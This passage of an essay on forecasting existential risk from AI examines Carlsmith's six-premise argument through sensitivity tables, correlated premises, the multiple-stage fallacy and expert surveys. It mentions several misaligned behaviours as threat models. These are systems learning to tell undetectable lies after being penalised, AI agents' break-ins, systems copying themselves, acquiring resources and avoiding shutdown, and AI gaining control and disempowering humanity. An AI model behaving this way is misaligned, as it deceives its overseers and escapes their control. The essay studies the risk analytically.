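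He does not assume that competition always makes products unsafe. Drug companies also race to be first, yet regulation and legal liability can stop them from abandoning safety. Releasing a dangerous product may also be expensive. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

The fourth premise includes society's response to warnings. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave in visible ways before anything does a trillion dollars of damage, so the premise is true only if people fail to respond adequately. They could fail by correcting the behaviour but not its cause. A system that developers penalise for lying may learn to tell only the lies they cannot detect. Developers may then see fewer warnings and think they have solved the problem.

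Even a clear warning may not stop everyone. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but governments have still not solved the problem. He also gives more hopeful examples, such as countries that cut back nuclear power after accidents and the widespread refusal to clone humans. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 fit both kinds of example so far, since they led companies to pause some of their work but not to agree on common limits.

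The fifth premise concerns whether people can contain damage that is already enormous. Laws, product recalls and international bans that had seemed impossible might become possible. But the safest systems may cost more or perform worse than unsafe ones, which would put cautious developers at a disadvantage unless they coordinated. Rapid progress would also leave everyone less time to respond.

### Changing one premise, then all of them

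A simple way to compare the premises is to raise and lower each one's probability by 20 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%, while keeping the other five at Carlsmith's original figures. The largest effects are listed first.

| Premise | Range tried | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 20% to 60% | 2.6% to 7.7% |
| 5. The systems disempower humanity | 20% to 60% | 2.6% to 7.7% |
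| 1. Developers can build the systems | 45% to 85% | 3.6% to 6.7% |
| 4. The systems do major damage | 45% to 85% | 3.6% to 6.7% |
| 2. There are strong incentives | 60% to 100% | 3.9% to 6.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 75% to 100% | 4.1% to 5.4% |

The third and fifth premises rank first because they have the lowest starting values. Twenty points is half of 40% but less than a third of 65%. The ranking would change if the ranges reflected how uncertain people are about each premise. Someone with little idea whether humanity could contain the systems might vary the fifth premise from 10% to 80%, which alone would move the total from 1.3% to 10.3%.

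No single change in the table raises the risk above 8%. Setting all six assumptions to the top of their ranges raises it to 26%, and setting them all to the bottom lowers it to 0.4%. Adding up the separate increases would give only 15%, and adding up the separate decreases would give a negative probability.

Carlsmith did a similar exercise with his own low and high values and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He cites this instability as a reason not to put much weight on the numbers.

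### When the premises fail together

The probabilities assigned to the six premises are unlikely to be all too high or all too low by chance, but a common cause could push several of them in the same direction. Fierce competition would tempt developers to accept weak safeguards and release systems early, and would make governments less willing to help each other after an accident. If the rivals are in a trust dilemma, a shift from one equilibrium to the other could affect these three premises together.

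The next table covers two equally likely futures. For the third, fourth and fifth premises, it uses invented figures that average to Carlsmith's, and for the other three it uses his.

| Premise | Fierce competition | Mutual restraint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 55% | 25% | 40% |
| 4. The systems do major damage | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| 5. The systems disempower humanity | 60% | 20% | 40% |
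| Total risk, including the other premises | 13.9% | 1.1% | 7.5% |

A forecaster who judged each premise separately would multiply the averages and get 5.1%. The correct figure is 7.5%, because the failures tend to occur together.

She could reach the right answer without mentioning competition, as long as each probability took account of the earlier premises. If the third premise turns out to be true, she is probably in the competitive future, so she should raise her probability for the fourth from 65% to 73%. If the fourth is also true, she should raise the fifth from 40% to 52%. Carlsmith intended his figures to be conditional in this way. To the extent that he succeeded, his 5% already accounts for these connections, and correcting for them again would overstate the risk. But he worries that people find it hard to imagine learning that an earlier premise is true, and that they treat the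 premises as less connected than they are.

The table also shows why studying one policy at a time may understate what coordination could do. If the competitive future is certain, the risk is 13.9%. Changing only the third premise to its value under restraint lowers the risk to 6.3%, changing only the fourth to 7.3%, and changing only the fifth to 4.6%. An agreement that achieved all three changes would lower it to 1.1%.

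Connections between premises can also lower the estimate. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten even fierce rivals into working together. If that lowered the probability of the fifth premise to 20% in both futures, the average risk would be 2.9%, compared with 5.1% from multiplying the averages. Whether these connections raise or lower the estimate depends on how people would react to such a disaster, and nobody has yet observed one caused by AI.

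### Do long chains make risks look small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that breaking an event into many stages can make almost anything look unlikely. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Assuming an even chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win.

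One surprising result does not prove the forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But the stages were clearly connected. A candidate who has survived the first three has shown he is more popular than expected, so his chance at the fourth should be better than even.

Someone could make the same mistake with AI by adding a premise that an existing one already covers. Suppose a critic extended Carlsmith's chain with the premise that nobody finds a way to switch the systems off, and gave it a 90% chance. If the systems have permanently disempowered humanity, nobody has switched them off, so the right figure is 100%. Ten such premises, at 90% each, would cut the estimated risk to about a third of its original value without adding any information.

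A chain of premises can also leave out some routes to catastrophe. An AI system might gain control through contracts and responsibilities that people gave it willingly, without first causing a trillion dollars of damage. The fourth premise would then be false, but humanity would still be disempowered. Carlsmith accepts that his estimate is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. The estimate also excludes cases where people use AI to seize power.

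His reply to the fallacy is that short arguments can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to happen. Some events require many conditions, and a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly may forget several of them. So the fact that one method can be biased doesn't show that another is better.

Carlsmith tested his figures by reducing the argument to three premises. He gave a 65% chance that developers could build the systems, a 35% chance that safe ones would then be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and a 20% chance that the unsafe ones would cause an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. If the number of premises alone had lowered his estimate, the shorter version's result should have been noticeably higher.

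The test is weak, though, because he already knew his answer to the longer version and, by his own account, had become used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also rewrote the argument in positive terms by estimating the chance that each step would not happen, but he kept the same steps and made the probabilities consistent with the first version. A stronger test would give the short chain to one randomly chosen group of experts and the long chain to another.

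Someone who sees catastrophe as the default would build a different chain, listing what has to go right for humanity to survive. Developers might need to solve the technical problem, governments might need to stop reckless projects, and every later system might need to be safe. Six requirements at 90% each would give a 53% chance of survival and a 47% risk of catastrophe. Reluctance to use very high probabilities could therefore make a pessimist's estimate of the risk too high, even though it could make Carlsmith's too low.

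The choice between the two chains depends on how one thinks societies deal with danger. The pessimist's chain leaves little room for people to get by with several partial remedies, as they have with nuclear weapons. But such remedies may not work if a single reckless developer can do irreversible harm. A forecaster who sees merit in both chains can take a weighted average of their risk estimates. If she gives 80% weight to a chain that yields a risk of 5% and 20% to one that yields 47%, her estimate is about 13%.

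### Ranges instead of single numbers

A forecaster who puts a premise at 60% may be fairly sure of that figure, or she may think 30% and 90% are equally plausible. Multiplying single numbers hides the difference. Suppose she is torn between 30% and 90% for each of six premises, and her uncertainty about each is unrelated to the others. There are 64 possible combinations:

| Premises with the higher value | Chance of this result | Risk of catastrophe |
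|---|---|---|
| None, one or two | 34% | below 0.7% |
| Three | 31% | 2.0% |
| Four | 23% | 5.9% |
| Five | 9% | 18% |
| All six | 2% | 53% |

The average risk is 4.7%, exactly what she would get by multiplying six probabilities of 60%. But the median is only 2.0%, and about two-thirds of the combinations give a risk below the average, because a few combinations with very high risks pull the average up. Replacing 60% with 30% in one premise halves the risk, while replacing 60% with 90% in another raises it by only half, so the high value doesn't fully offset the low one.

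Somebody who wants the probability of catastrophe should use the average rather than the 2% figure. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two planes a passenger boards, one with a 1% chance of crashing and the other with a 21% chance. Before the toss, she has an 11% chance of being in a crash. The geometric mean of the two figures, which is the square root of their product, is 4.6%, which is too low to use when deciding how much insurance to buy.

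For two uncertain premises x and y, the average of the product is

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E means the average and cov is the covariance, which is positive when x and y tend to be high together. If the uncertainties are unrelated, the covariance is zero, and widening the range around each premise leaves the average risk unchanged as long as the premises' own averages stay the same. Greater uncertainty makes the typical result lower, but it doesn't make the world safer.

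*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) replaces single numbers with distributions in the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The paper estimates the chance that humans are alone, which depends on the whole distribution because the average number of civilisations can be large even when there is a good chance that the true number is zero. A forecaster estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, by contrast, needs only the average of the distribution.

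The typical result also depends on which outcome she breaks into steps. If six things must all go right for humanity to survive, and she is torn between 30% and 90% for each, her median chance of survival is 2% and her median risk is 98%. This reverses the effect on her median risk, although she is just as uncertain about each step.

The spread is still useful for planning. The table gives a 34% chance that the true risk is below 0.7% and an 11% chance that it is at least 18%. A government might accept heavy economic losses to avoid a risk of 18%, but not to avoid one below 0.7%. Research that shows which figure is closer to the truth can therefore be valuable even if it is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it.

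### When an optimist is optimistic about everything

The calculation assumed that uncertainty about each premise was independent of uncertainty about the others. That assumption matters a great deal when the figures come from different people. If an optimist gives every premise 30% and a pessimist gives every premise 90%, their totals are 0.07% and 53%, which average 27%.

An analyst could instead choose at random, for each premise separately, whose answer to use. This produces the same 64 combinations as before, with an average of 4.7%. Both calculations use the same answers, so the average falls from 27% to 4.7% only because the analyst has mixed answers from different people.

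Mixing different people's estimates is reasonable if each person's mistakes about the premises are unrelated. Someone may know a lot about training AI systems but little about how governments respond to disasters, and taking her whole view would let her weakest judgement count as much as her strongest. Mixing is less reasonable if each person's answers come from one underlying picture of AI. In that case, if an optimist is wrong about the first premise, we have reason to trust his later figures less too.

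In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and safety. Their answers tended to fall into two groups. Experts who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that people could always switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

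Someone with the first view would probably assign low probabilities to several premises in Carlsmith's chain. If AI remains a tool, there is less reason to expect the planning systems in the second premise, the hidden dangers in the third or a failure to contain them in the fifth. An analyst who mixed the two groups' answers would create many imaginary experts who believe that AI will have dangerous goals but will be easy to turn off.

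However, the groups partly overlap. Field treats correlations of 0.25 and above as links between beliefs, a threshold low enough that many people could still hold mixed views. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were generally overstated, so some people must have agreed with both. The true effect of combining answers is probably between the effect of keeping each person's answers together and that of mixing answers freely across people.

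The small sample also limits what can be concluded from the survey. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people contacted replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 9%, or roughly ten people, worked on AI safety. On a scale from 1 to 5, the safety researchers gave an average score of 1.3 to the statement that people can always turn misbehaving systems off, compared with 2.9 from academics, but most of the safety researchers were recruited through one fellowship programme, and ten people from similar backgrounds are too few to represent the field.

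Field also found that people who knew least about the theory of AI safety were the least worried. Better information might make people more concerned, but people who are already concerned also have more reason to read about the subject. The published figures for familiarity are not entirely consistent. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek similar things, such as self-preservation. But according to a table in the paper, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so 37% knew at least a little about it.

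Experts' beliefs about two events can be connected even when the events are not. An expert may be pessimistic about both safety tests and government regulation because she is pessimistic by temperament, even if the success of one would have no effect on the other. Everyone might also overlook a real connection between them. Surveys can show how people's answers are related, but measuring the connection between fast deployment and failed correction requires evidence about companies and governments.

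### Letting events happen in a different order

Giving each premise a range of probabilities does not change the structure of the argument. In Carlsmith's version, a catastrophe happens if every premise comes true before 2070, but the premises do not include a date by which researchers might solve the safety problem. Progress on safety therefore lowers the probability of individual premises, and the argument does not model whether a solution would arrive before the danger.

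Suppose a forecaster expects dangerous AI in ten years and a reliable safety method in twelve. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if dangerous AI comes first and zero if the safety method does. Using only these two dates, she concludes that the safety method will arrive too late and reports 10%.

Now suppose she is unsure about both dates. She thinks dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in 5, 10 or 20 years, and the safety method in 6, 12 or 24. The middle dates are the same as before. If the two arrival times are independent, there are nine equally likely pairs, and safety comes first in three of them. Her estimate falls from 10% to 6.7%, even though she is no more optimistic about the average danger or the likely result of a late solution.

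But the two dates may depend on the same thing, such as how quickly AI can automate research. If safety takes 6 years when dangerous AI takes 5, 12 when it takes 10, and 24 when it takes 20, then safety is always late and the risk returns to 10%. A forecaster who improves her model's structure but overlooks this connection could therefore replace one error with another.

Adding time also lets other events interfere. A war could destroy data centres before anyone built dangerous AI, or governments could pause development after an accident and give safety researchers longer to work. These events would change the order in different ways, not all of which would make people safer. Each extra event needs a probability and a date, so a more realistic structure may have inputs that nobody can estimate well. Carlsmith's simpler chain avoids some false precision by not specifying exactly how safety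 research works.

### What would change forecasters' minds

If forecasters disagree because they picture the future differently, they may be able to name events that would show which picture is better. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic at 0.12%.

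How an analyst combines those two medians matters more than most of the assumptions discussed above. Their ordinary average is about 10%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 1.7%, because it treats a change from 0.1% to 1% as large. The ordinary average suits an analyst who thinks one group is roughly right but does not know which, while averaging the log odds suits one who thinks each group has part of the evidence.

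The participants discussed their reasons for weeks and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. Neither group moved far towards the other. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

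A single dramatic event could even increase the gap. Suppose a worried forecaster at 20% thinks such a finding has a 40% chance of happening, and would raise her estimate to 29% if it did. To be consistent, she must lower it to 14% if it does not, since

0.4 × 29% + 0.6 × 14% = 20%

Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% gives the finding a 5% chance of occurring and would raise his estimate to 1% if it did. That would be an eightfold increase, while her estimate would rise by less than half, but the gap between them would grow from 20 points to 28. If the finding did not occur, his estimate would barely change and hers would fall by six points.

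In a second project by the institute, *Conditional Trees* (2024), researchers looked for more informative questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled forecasters about which events would change their minds, and drew up 75 questions. They then asked eight skilled forecasters how the answers would affect their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100. The average new question due to be settled by 2030 was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The method is a useful improvement, but it relies on eight people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and those may be wrong.

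These studies are better at identifying where people disagree about AI itself than at measuring the effect of coordination or rationality. The question about systems that copy themselves concerns what AI can do. None of Field's nine statements is about whether rivals would keep an agreement or whether company leaders would act on accurate information. Field did ask how soon people wanted AGI, but this measures their preference, not what they expect others to do. Carlsmith discusses both coordination and poor judgement at length, but does not separate them when he varies his premises. The Delphi study comes closest among the surveys, but neither of its scenarios specifies an agreement between rivals.

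Researchers could directly test whether a verified agreement reduces risk as much when AI progress is fast as when it is slow. They would ask the same forecasters to estimate the risk under four conditions: fast progress with and without an agreement, and slow progress with and without one. They would also ask how likely each combination is. They could then repeat the questions, specifying whether the leading developers understand the danger. Answering for all eight conditions would be tiring, and people may confuse them. Giving each forecaster two or three at random would be easier and would still allow researchers to compare the effect of an agreement under fast and slow progress.
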